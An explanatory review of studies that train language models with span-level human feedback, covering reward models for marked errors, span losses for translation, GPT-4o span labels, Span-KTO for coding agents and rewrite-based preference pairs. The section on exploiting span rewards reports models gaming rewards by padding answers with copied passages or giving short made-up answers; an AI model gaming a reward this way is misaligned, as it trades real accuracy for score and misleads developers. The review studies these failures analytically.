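Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained span reward models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their language model answered ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams moved to St. Louis, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Human-written answers averaged about 65 words.

Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen through a qualifying test, marked every error they found in one response per question. They first looked for irrelevant or repeated text, then checked the facts only in the remaining text. They recorded missing information by marking the passage sentences that the response should have used. Finally, they corrected the response.

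When two people marked each of 300 responses, they seldom chose exactly the same span boundaries. They agreed much better on whether a given sentence contained an error, so Wu and colleagues trained their reward models to judge fixed units of text.

| Error type | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
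| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% |

These agreement figures include agreement by chance. About half of the sentence parts in the training data had an error of the first type, so two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. The 83% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66. Three-quarters of the responses lacked information, so kappa for the last row is about 0.6.

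A unit counted as faulty if a mark of the right type overlapped it, and otherwise as free of errors. Treating unmarked text as good is safer here than in studies where marking was optional, because the workers had instructions to find every error. However, the professional translators in the study by Riley and colleagues had similar instructions and still missed many errors.

The first two reward models are classifiers that return +1 for a clean unit and −1 for a faulty one. The third scores the whole response for completeness. It was trained on pairs of responses that a program ranked by how closely their use of the passages matched that of a corrected response.

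### Rewards at the end of each segment

In ordinary RLHF the whole reward arrives at the last token. Wu and colleagues instead pay each reward at the last token of the segment it concerns:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ is the error type, $L_k$ is the number of segments for that type, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's score and $w_k$ is its weight, which was 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, applied at each token.

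For the Bush answer, suppose that the relevance model accepts every part, the fact model rejects the second sentence and the completeness score is 1. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

| Last token of | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… United States in 2006." | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.8 |
| "… and served two terms," | +0.3 | – | – | +0.3 |
| "… to January 2009." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

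The penalty for "Florida" comes at the end of the sentence, 13 words after the mistake. PPO credits each token by comparing the rewards at that token and later with the value model's prediction. The first sentence therefore keeps its own reward, but PPO also penalizes "served two terms" for the "Florida" mistake until the value model learns to distinguish the two.

### Results in question answering

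Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model, on 1,000 human answers. They then collected marks on its responses to another 2,853 questions and trained it further using PPO with the three reward models. For comparison, they had the same workers judge the six pairs among four responses to each question, and trained a second model on those preferences in the usual way. They trained a third model to imitate human answers to all 3,853 questions.

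| Training | Sentence parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| 3,853 human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| 1,000 answers, then preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| 1,000 answers, then span rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three columns favour the model in the last row, since they come from the same reward models that trained it. A human evaluation on 200 questions is better evidence. Annotators found fewer factual errors in the responses of the model trained on span rewards than in any other model's. They also judged its responses more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

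People asked about overall quality preferred the span-trained model in 30.5% of cases (61) and the preference-trained one in 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Span rewards reduced the errors they targeted, but this evaluation doesn't show that people liked the answers more.

The preference baseline was also weak. Its reward model predicted only 57.2% of human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues think this is because long answers are hard to compare as a whole. They may be right, but the experiment still compared fairly accurate reward models with one that had hardly learned the task, and a better preference model could have narrowed the gap.

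Annotators took about six minutes per question either to mark and correct one response or to read four responses and compare them in pairs. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes. For 2,853 questions, that is roughly 285 hours of marking and correcting or 713 hours of writing. Comparing just two responses would presumably have been faster than marking one this thoroughly.

### A test that changed only where the reward arrived

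A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of location. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without producing toxic text. They scored its output with Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human labels, which rates a text from 0 to 1.

One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, 1 minus the toxicity of the whole output $y$. The other gave each sentence $s_j$ a reward equal to the change it caused:

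$$R(j) = \text{tox}(s_1 \ldots s_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(s_1 \ldots s_j)$$

When these rewards are summed, every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is $\text{tox}(\text{empty text}) - \text{tox}(y)$, which differs from the single reward only by a constant. Apart from this constant, both versions gave the same total credit for the same text and differed only in its timing.

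| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the score of the most toxic of four outputs, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the text, and a low value suggests fluency. Rewards after each sentence cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for one reward at the end, and left fluency almost unchanged. The gain is large given that outputs had at most 48 tokens, enough for only two or three sentences. The two versions also used different training settings, each chosen from the same search, so the timing of rewards may not account for all of the difference, and no person marked any of the sentences.

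### A loss for marked translation errors

A developer who already has marked text can train on it without a reward model. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, did this with the error marks that professional translators had made for the WMT competitions of 2020 and 2021. These cover about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations by competing systems. The researchers call their method Training with Annotations. It treats text in three ways:

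$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log p_{\text{span}} & \text{unmarked text before the first error} \\ -w \log\,(1 - p_{\text{span}}) & \text{a marked error} \\ 0 & \text{unmarked text after the first error} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a span, $p_{\text{span}}$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight $w$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The first line is ordinary imitation, as in the weighted likelihood of Petrushkov and colleagues. The second line, called an unlikelihood loss, is large when the model is likely to repeat the error and falls to zero as the probability of the error does.

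The penalty applies to the span as a whole because an error span usually contains tokens that aren't errors themselves. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". The model splits the wrong word, "disguise", into "dis" and "guise". But "guise" is the right continuation after "a blessing in dis", so training shouldn't discourage it.

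We can use invented probabilities to compare how strongly separate token penalties and a single span penalty push each token's raw score. The push is $p_t$ with a separate penalty for every token and, when $w$ is 1, $(1-p_t)\,\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1-p_{\text{span}}}$ with a single penalty for the span.

| Token | Probability | Push, separate penalties | Push, one penalty for the span |
|---|---|---|---|
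| dis | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| guise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Separate penalties push hardest on the token to which the model assigns the highest probability, which here is not the token at fault. A single penalty puts almost all of the push on "dis", where other tokens were also plausible. The single penalty therefore suits human marks, since annotators rarely agree on exact boundaries and often include a word too many.

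Zhang and colleagues also tried minimizing $\log p_{\text{span}}$, which amounts to giving errors a negative weight in the weighted likelihood. This loss has no lower bound, so training keeps reducing the probability of an error that the model has already stopped making. It did much worse in both language pairs, and in Chinese–English it was also worse than leaving the errors out. Kreutzer and colleagues had some success with negative weights, but only in a short fine-tuning run on about a thousand sentences.

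### Which parts of the loss helped

Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time to a translation model with 602 million parameters. They scored the results with the automatic metrics MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better).

| Training | MetricX, English–German | COMET, English–German | MetricX, Chinese–English | COMET, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
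| Imitating all the translations | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Leaving out marked errors | 3.488 | 0.487 | 4.120 | 0.283 |
| Penalizing marked errors | 3.325 | 0.495 | 4.088 | 0.284 |
| Also leaving out text after the first error | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

Plain imitation, which ignores the marks, produced half of the total MetricX gain in English–German and four-fifths in Chinese–English. The translations came from systems that were mostly better than the model being trained, so copying them helped even though they contained errors.

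Leaving out text after the first error made the largest difference of any step that used the marks, but only in English–German. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on words after an error teaches the model how to continue a text it should never produce. In the earlier example "The crisis is above soon", their loss would ignore "soon", which Petrushkov and colleagues had kept. In the older experiments, endorsed words remained useful even with noise around them, and dropping those that followed an error showed no benefit in Chinese–English either.

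Another possible reason for the English–German gain is that cutting each translation at its first error also filters for quality, since it removes most of the text from bad translations and little or none from good ones. Cutting the same translations at random points, or removing the same amount of text from each, would help separate the two explanations.

A second comparison added human reference translations to the training data and included methods that use the marks only to judge whole translations.

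| Training on translations and references | MetricX, English–German | COMET, English–German | MetricX, Chinese–English | COMET, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by their marks | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Imitating only error-free texts | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Unlikelihood loss on whole translations | 3.158 | 0.485 | 3.993 | 0.284 |
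| Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

The span method scored best in every column, but its lead over imitating error-free texts was small. In English–German, knowing where the errors were accounts for about 5% of the MetricX gain over the untrained model and 17% of the COMET gain. In Chinese–English, it accounts for 4% of the MetricX gain and almost none of the COMET gain. Kreutzer and colleagues similarly found that location accounted for about a seventh of the gain from their marks.

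The whole-translation version of the unlikelihood loss is not a strong baseline. The probability of a complete translation is the product of about 39 token probabilities. If these average 0.7, the product is about one in a million, so the penalty for a faulty translation is close to zero.

All of these results come from automatic metrics, and no human raters compared the outputs. MetricX was trained on the marks from 2020 and 2021, so it may favour a model trained on the same marks. COMET was not trained on them, and it also ranked the span method first when references were included.

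### Good and poor spans from GPT-4o

Both of these studies used errors marked by people. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gave credit for good spans, but its labels came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o reasoned about each response's quality, wrote a short critique, and then quoted phrases from the response that were good or poor according to the critique. In one summary of a Reddit post, it listed "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor. The instructions for summaries allowed at most two good spans and two poor ones.

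The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these labels to write the critique and list the spans for new responses. Each token $y_t$ then gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it is in a good span, −1 if it is in a poor one, and 0 otherwise. Instead of one score multiplying the whole gradient, as in REINFORCE, every token has its own:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

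Wang and colleagues feed these rewards into PPO, along with a penalty for drift. PPO discounts a reward as it passes it back to earlier tokens. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.95, one given 20 tokens later counts only 36% as much as an immediate one. The paper presents this as making early feedback nearly three times as effective, but that ratio comes entirely from the discount. Even without a discount, a poor phrase early in the response no longer lowers the reward given after a good ending.

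The table compares this method with standard training on three tasks. It shows ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with human summaries) for summaries, the average share of problems solved on four tests for programming, and the AlpacaEval score for general questions.

| Training | Summaries | Programming | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
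| PPO, one reward per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| PPO, span labels made without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| PPO, span labels made after reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

The last two rows differ only in how GPT-4o made the labels. When it marked spans without reasoning first, the trained model scored lower on programming and general questions than with one reward per response, and lower on programming than the starting model. So span labels don't always improve training, and careless ones can make the model worse. Quick human marking could have the same problem if it produces labels like those GPT-4o made without reasoning.

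Labelling more of the text didn't help either. When the researchers labelled individual tokens, coverage rose from 30% of the text to about 70%, but the summary score fell to 0.196, no better than the starting model's. Most of the extra labels were on verbs and function words that have little to do with quality. Nikulkov also suspects that true token-level rewards may be too noisy and suggests summing them over sentences or steps.

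Since GPT-4o made the labels, these results support training on spans labeled good or poor, but they aren't evidence that people can supply such labels cheaply or accurately. One variant used human feedback and scored 0.286 on summaries, nearly as high as the 0.291 with GPT-4o's labels. But this feedback was apparently the written comments that Scheurer and colleagues had collected, not quick marks.

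### Human labels on long coding sessions

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, tests human labels for training agents that write software over many steps. A span here is everything the agent did in answer to one user request, so it can be much longer than a sentence. Each span has a positive, neutral or negative label from human feedback.

The Qwen researchers first tried a weighted likelihood, with a weight of 1.2 for positive spans, 1 for neutral spans, and a range of values for negative spans. The table shows the average share of problems solved on three versions of SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software.

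| Weight on negative spans | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (ordinary imitation) | 41.8% |

Leaving out negative text made the agent worse, although leaving out marked errors had improved the translation models. Span length probably explains the contrast. A wrong phrase in a translation contains little else worth learning, whereas a failed attempt at a programming task can include many sensible steps. But the scores don't rise steadily with the weight, so some of the differences between them may be noise.

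The second method, Span-KTO, applies KTO's loss to each span instead of each response. It computes $m$ over the span's tokens and replaces the reference point $z_0$ with a running average over all spans. Neutral spans are trained with ordinary imitation. This loss can push the agent away from what it did in a negative span, which the weights in the table can't do because they are never below zero. Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation and about 55% for the weighted likelihood. On a private benchmark, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%, though outsiders can't check that result. On a test of following instructions, Span-KTO scored 67.4% and the weighted likelihood scored 67.0%.

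These are the largest gains from human labels on parts of a session, but the labels covered whole turns, which makes them closer to a thumbs-up than to a highlighted phrase. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark phrases they liked and disliked, but used those phrases to guide rewriting rather than as rewards.

### Location or number

The gains in these studies could come from the location of the labels or from having more information about each response. The table compares who marked the responses, what they marked and how closely each experiment came to testing the effect of location alone.

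| Experiment | Who marked | What they marked | Closest test of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, questions | Crowdworkers | Errors | Preferences over whole responses |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Automatic detector | Change with each sentence | Same total reward, paid at the end |
| Zhang and colleagues | Professional translators | Errors | Same marks, reduced to a verdict on each translation |
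| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Good and poor phrases | Labels on more tokens |
| *The Verification Horizon* | People giving feedback | Good, neutral and bad turns | Discarding failed sessions |

The toxicity experiment is the cleanest test because it keeps the scorer and the total reward the same. In the question-answering experiment, the two kinds of training differed in the number of reward models, the error types and the questions annotators answered. Wang and colleagues changed even more at once, since their PPO baseline learned from existing preferences instead of GPT-4o's critiques. Labelling more tokens also changed the number of labels and their positions.

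A direct test of whether the marks' positions matter would move the marks in each response to random positions, keeping their number and length the same. If training on the moved marks worked nearly as well, the marks would be useful mainly as a count of faults. Kreutzer and colleagues compared human marks with random ones, but none of these later studies made that comparison.

In the experiments in the table, people marked errors or whole turns, and only GPT-4o marked good phrases. When training on the human-marked data rewarded text, it was because nobody had objected to that text. None of the experiments trained a model on phrases that people had explicitly approved and compared the result with training on the same people's error marks.

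### How a model can exploit span rewards

Like any reward model, a span reward model makes mistakes that training can exploit. Adding up rewards over segments creates another problem because the total depends on the response's length. If the reward model only penalizes errors, an empty response gets the best possible score, and if it only rewards good spans, padding a response with safe, true sentences raises the score without limit.

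The reward models of Wu and colleagues return +1 or −1, so a segment with probability $p$ of acceptance receives an average reward of $w(2p-1)$, where $w$ is the reward model's weight. Before reinforcement learning, the fact model accepted 73.5% of sentences in the validation data, so an extra sentence added about 0.24 to the reward from that model. The relevance model accepted 51.4% of sentence parts, so an extra part added almost nothing on average. Writing more therefore increased the total reward, and copying from the passages increased it most, because copied sentences were nearly always factual. Only the relevance model's penalty for unnecessary text discouraged this.

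Wu and colleagues tested the balance by removing one reward model at a time. The table shows the results on validation questions, with length in tokens.

| Rewards | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
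| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The model could exploit each reward when another was missing. Without the relevance reward, it copied long stretches of the passages and wrote answers close to the 200-token limit. Its completeness score was nearly three times as high as with all three rewards, but its answers overlapped much less with human answers. Without the fact reward, it gave short, direct answers and made up more of them than it had before training.

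Small changes in weight had similar effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened the average test answer from 99 to 75 tokens and lowered the share of sentences judged factual from 81.6% to 76.0%. Lowering it to 0.2 lengthened answers to 110 tokens and raised that share to 86.0%. Wu and colleagues present adjusting the weights as a way to adapt a model to different users. A developer's choice of weights, which no annotator has approved, can therefore affect factual accuracy as much as the training did.

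With all three rewards, answers were only about 5% longer than the starting model's, and human annotators confirmed the drop in factual errors, so it is unlikely that the main gains came from exploiting the reward models. In the toxicity experiment, extra text can't accumulate reward because the total depends only on the final score. The variety of the model's word sequences also stayed the same, which suggests that it didn't learn to write bland text.

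Zhang and colleagues avoided exploitation by using no reward model. They tested whether an AI model could mark new translations, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an F1 of only 0.19 against human marks, and about six in seven of the characters it marked were false alarms. Without such a model, the training data included marks only on other systems' errors, not on those of the model being trained.

Wang and colleagues had more reason to check for exploitation, because their policy trained against predicted spans. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens that the reward model labelled poor had the same label from GPT-4o, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o labelled poor. It did much better on code, at 84% and 71%. Human reviewers accepted between 82% and 94% of its annotations, but they were judging existing marks, and Riley and colleagues found that reviewers doing this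 can leave false marks in place.

Every token in a good span receives a reward of +1 in this method, so a long good phrase earns more than a short one that says the same thing. The paper doesn't report output lengths, which would show whether the model learned to favor longer phrases. Overlap with human summaries improved, which padding alone would be unlikely to achieve. The perplexity of the summaries fell to 25.4, compared with 28.5 after ordinary PPO and 37.4 for human summaries. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, but we can't tell from perplexity alone whether it is clearer or emptier.

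Span-KTO also trains without a reward model, on sessions that people have already labelled. The Qwen researchers used an AI judge to score the agent's behaviour separately from whether it solved the problem. On problems it failed to solve, it scored 34.5% higher on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication than after ordinary imitation. On solved problems, no score rose by more than 6.8%. These results suggest that the agent learned better habits and not just how to pass tests, but they depend on an AI judge whose errors the comparison doesn't measure.

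## Training experiments in which the model rewrites the disliked spans

An annotator who marks a phrase as bad doesn't supply a replacement. The methods in the last section left such phrases out of training or made the model less likely to produce them. CH-Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite the disliked spans one at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

### From marks to preference pairs

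The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered demanding questions that GPT-4.1 had written about a supplied document, which could be a Yelp review, a news article, a Wikipedia page or a research paper. One question asked for a staff training programme based on a customer's description of a restaurant.

Four annotators read two responses to each question, marked what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons for each mark and chose the better response. The reasons came from a pilot with three other people and included "It's too wordy" for disliked spans and "It states a useful fact" for liked ones. Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per mark. The marks covered about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 words per mark.

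Llama then received its own response, the document, and the marks with their reasons. It was instructed to repair one disliked span per step, working from the beginning of the response to the end, and to write out the whole response each time. It could also adjust the surrounding text. A program compared successive versions. If any step changed several places at once, the program rejected the whole sequence and Llama tried again.

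One response discusses an unhappy review of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy. The paper prints only the first and last versions, but two of the changes show how the steps work:

| Version | End of the opening paragraph | Comment on the toppings |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $a^0$ | "Upon closer analysis, we can infer the reviewer's implicit expectations …" | The reviewer expects a generous amount |
| After one repair, $a^1$ | Gone | The same |
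| After two repairs, $a^2$ | Gone | Toppings should cover each chip, and a poor ratio makes the dish unsatisfying |

This gives two preference pairs, with $a^1$ preferred to $a^0$ and $a^2$ to $a^1$. The 277 responses contained 1,303 disliked spans, which gave 1,303 pairs.

No annotator checked the repairs. The second repair above made the comment much longer, although the instructions were to keep to about the original length unless the feedback required more. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, because it can mix two styles or two aims.

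Llama was also given the liked spans, but none of its steps dealt with them, so they could help only by showing what to keep. Annotators marked only 145 liked spans, so at least 132 of the 277 responses had none. Endorsements therefore contributed little, and the experiment is mostly evidence about marking disliked text.

### What the marks cost

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 36 seconds (9%) more than the 419 for a plain choice. That would leave about 3.5 seconds for each of roughly ten marks, including selecting a passage and ticking nearly four reasons. Nobody works that fast, so marking must have replaced some of the time annotators would otherwise have spent comparing the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues think that choosing between two long answers already requires people to form reasons, and that writing them down adds little. They cite Zaidan and colleagues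 in support, but most annotators in that study took about twice as long when they marked rationales. Those annotators were judging film reviews, which is quick, so marking added proportionally more time. The 9% overhead probably holds only where the comparison is itself slow.

CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per preference pair. Two marked responses give an average of 9.4 pairs from repairs and one from the comparison, so each pair takes 44 seconds instead of 419. This overstates the gain, and they warn in a footnote against simply counting pairs. The repairs of one response share most of their text, so ten of them hold much less information than ten separate comparisons. The calculation also includes the comparison pair, which training on the repairs never used.

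The fair comparison is with the model trained on plain choices, which scored 1465. The footnote's figures instead show a rise in rating from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more time, but training both of those models required the marks.

CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether people could do less work by reading a single response, marking only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about, or not giving reasons. They tested none of these options.

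### What human judges preferred

The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pair and had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. They summarised 263 comparisons as Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the first should win with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

An AI judge compared answers to 138 prompts in the same way. The intervals in the table are for the difference from the model in the last row, as rated by people.

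| Training | Pairs | Elo, people | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitating the fully repaired responses | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| The better of two responses | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First repair only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and fully repaired response | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
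| Single repairs, a subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Single repairs, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

By the formula, the model trained on all the repairs should beat the one trained on plain choices 73% of the time, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. Its expected win rate is 53% against the model trained on only the original and fully repaired responses, so the intermediate steps added no significant gain. A developer could therefore ask for one complete rewrite instead of a series of repairs.

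The number of pairs hardly mattered either. Training on 277 single repairs gave a rating only 14 points below training on all 1,303, which is the best reason to distrust the ninefold figure. But the choice of repairs did seem to matter. Training on an equal number of first repairs scored 95 points lower with people and 167 lower with the AI judge, probably because the first disliked span is usually near the start, so the model learned mostly about openings. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that one mark per response could be enough, but if so, it shouldn't always be on the first fault.

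Training the model to imitate the repaired responses did not improve its ratings. The ratings improved only when the training data also included the faulty text next to the repair, much as the translation model of Xu, Sharaf and colleagues improved when its training included worse translations.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about human feedback. Seven models make 21 pairs, so people judged each pair only about 12 times. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and 277 annotated responses. The models trained on repairs also started from the version that had imitated the repaired responses, while the model trained on plain choices started from the original Llama. Imitation alone brought no gain, but it could have made the next stage of training easier.

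### Why similar pairs can break DPO

When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on single repairs with DPO, the model sometimes degenerated completely. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and it can do so while both fall. The lost probability can go to unwanted text. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

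They showed this with single words by training OLMo 1B, a small open model, to answer one prompt with "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

The cause lies in how a model scores words. It multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, by a vector $W_z$ for each word $z$. DPO moves the state in the direction that separates the two words fastest, $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, so the score of every word changes in proportion to

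$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$$

Suppose each vector has only two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis. The direction of movement is then $(-1, 0) - (-1.5, 1) = (0.5, -1)$.

| Word | Invented vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but less likely relative to "Yes". The two negative words share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remainder points partly towards agreement, because "Never" is more negative than "No".

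Training on whole responses can also reduce the behavior it is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training used pairs of the model's own answers, and in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each response, giving $S^+$ for the preferred one and $S^-$ for the other, and compute

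$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

In their tests, pairs with a higher score always caused more displacement. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so a small edit isn't dangerous merely because it is small. Two identical responses score zero, and the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. By this measure, a repair that cuts a sentence, like the first one in the nacho example, should carry more risk than one that adds a sentence, though neither group tested that.

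Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an imitation term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less. Razin and colleagues conclude that preference pairs should be clearly distinct. This advice is hard to follow when pairs are built from local repairs, which are meant to differ in one place.

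### How anchored losses respond

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues take the opposite view of the data. They want pairs that differ as little as possible, so that training can't latch on to irrelevant differences, and they change the loss instead. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) controls the direction in which each response moves, as well as the gap. With $r(y) = \beta\,m(y)$ as before, the two versions for pairs are

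$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

Here are three possible results of training, all with a gap of 2 between the rewards:

| $r(y_w)$ | $r(y_l)$ | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.13 | **−0.46** | −0.15 |
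| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | **−0.61** |

DPO trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, whether both become more likely, both become less likely, or the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less. APO-zero trains the model to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down trains it to make both less likely, the rejected response more so.

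D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred responses are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. APO-down did best for every kind of repair, and DPO did best for plain choices between two responses. This fits the recommendation, because Llama wrote the repairs itself and had already been trained to imitate the final versions, and most intermediate versions still contained text that the annotator disliked.

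The best loss seems to depend on who or what revises the answers, since the order of the losses was reversed when GPT-4 Turbo revised the answers of a similar Llama model. APO-zero produced the largest gain in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard in the best round of training. APO-down lowered the average score by 5.2 and 3.6 points on the two versions of the test, and DPO changed it by −1.7 and +2.8 points.

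APO-down doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because it is designed to lower the preferred response's probability. It also doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, people liked the resulting answers, so the probability apparently went to acceptable text. Training may have stayed stable because APO's updates, like KTO's and unlike DPO's, shrink as a response's probability moves far from its starting value in either direction.

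### Whether the model needed the marks

Llama might also have improved if it had revised its responses without any feedback and trained on the results. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't run this control, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the improvement came from the human marks and how much from revision itself.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran the closest later test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a comment on the error and once without. In a second test, the faults and comments came from 1,000 real conversations.

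| Model revising | Planted errors fixed, without / with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% / 77.9% | 26% / 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% / 95.6% | 70% / 89% |

Feedback helped both models, and it helped the small one far more on planted errors. CH-Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of Qwen3 8B, so the marks probably did contribute in their study. The marks would probably contribute less with a stronger model.

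Part of the gap comes from the test's design, however. The test counts only whether a revision fixed the fault described in the feedback, so a model revising without feedback may have fixed some other weakness and got no credit. For planted errors, the feedback also came from the model that had planted them, so it was as accurate as feedback can be. In the real conversations, an AI judge decided whether a complaint was resolved, and it agreed poorly with people (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

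Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an AI judge can miss improvements made with human feedback. They took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It picked the right one 80.9% of the time when Qwen had revised planted errors, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. On real conversations, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that human feedback doesn't help.

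*FINEST* (2026), a study of answers on sensitive topics, gives some indirect support. Revisions guided by a detailed evaluation of the answer scored better than revisions in which the model simply refined its own text. But evaluations that gave scores helped more than those that pointed out errors, so locating the faults may not have been what helped.

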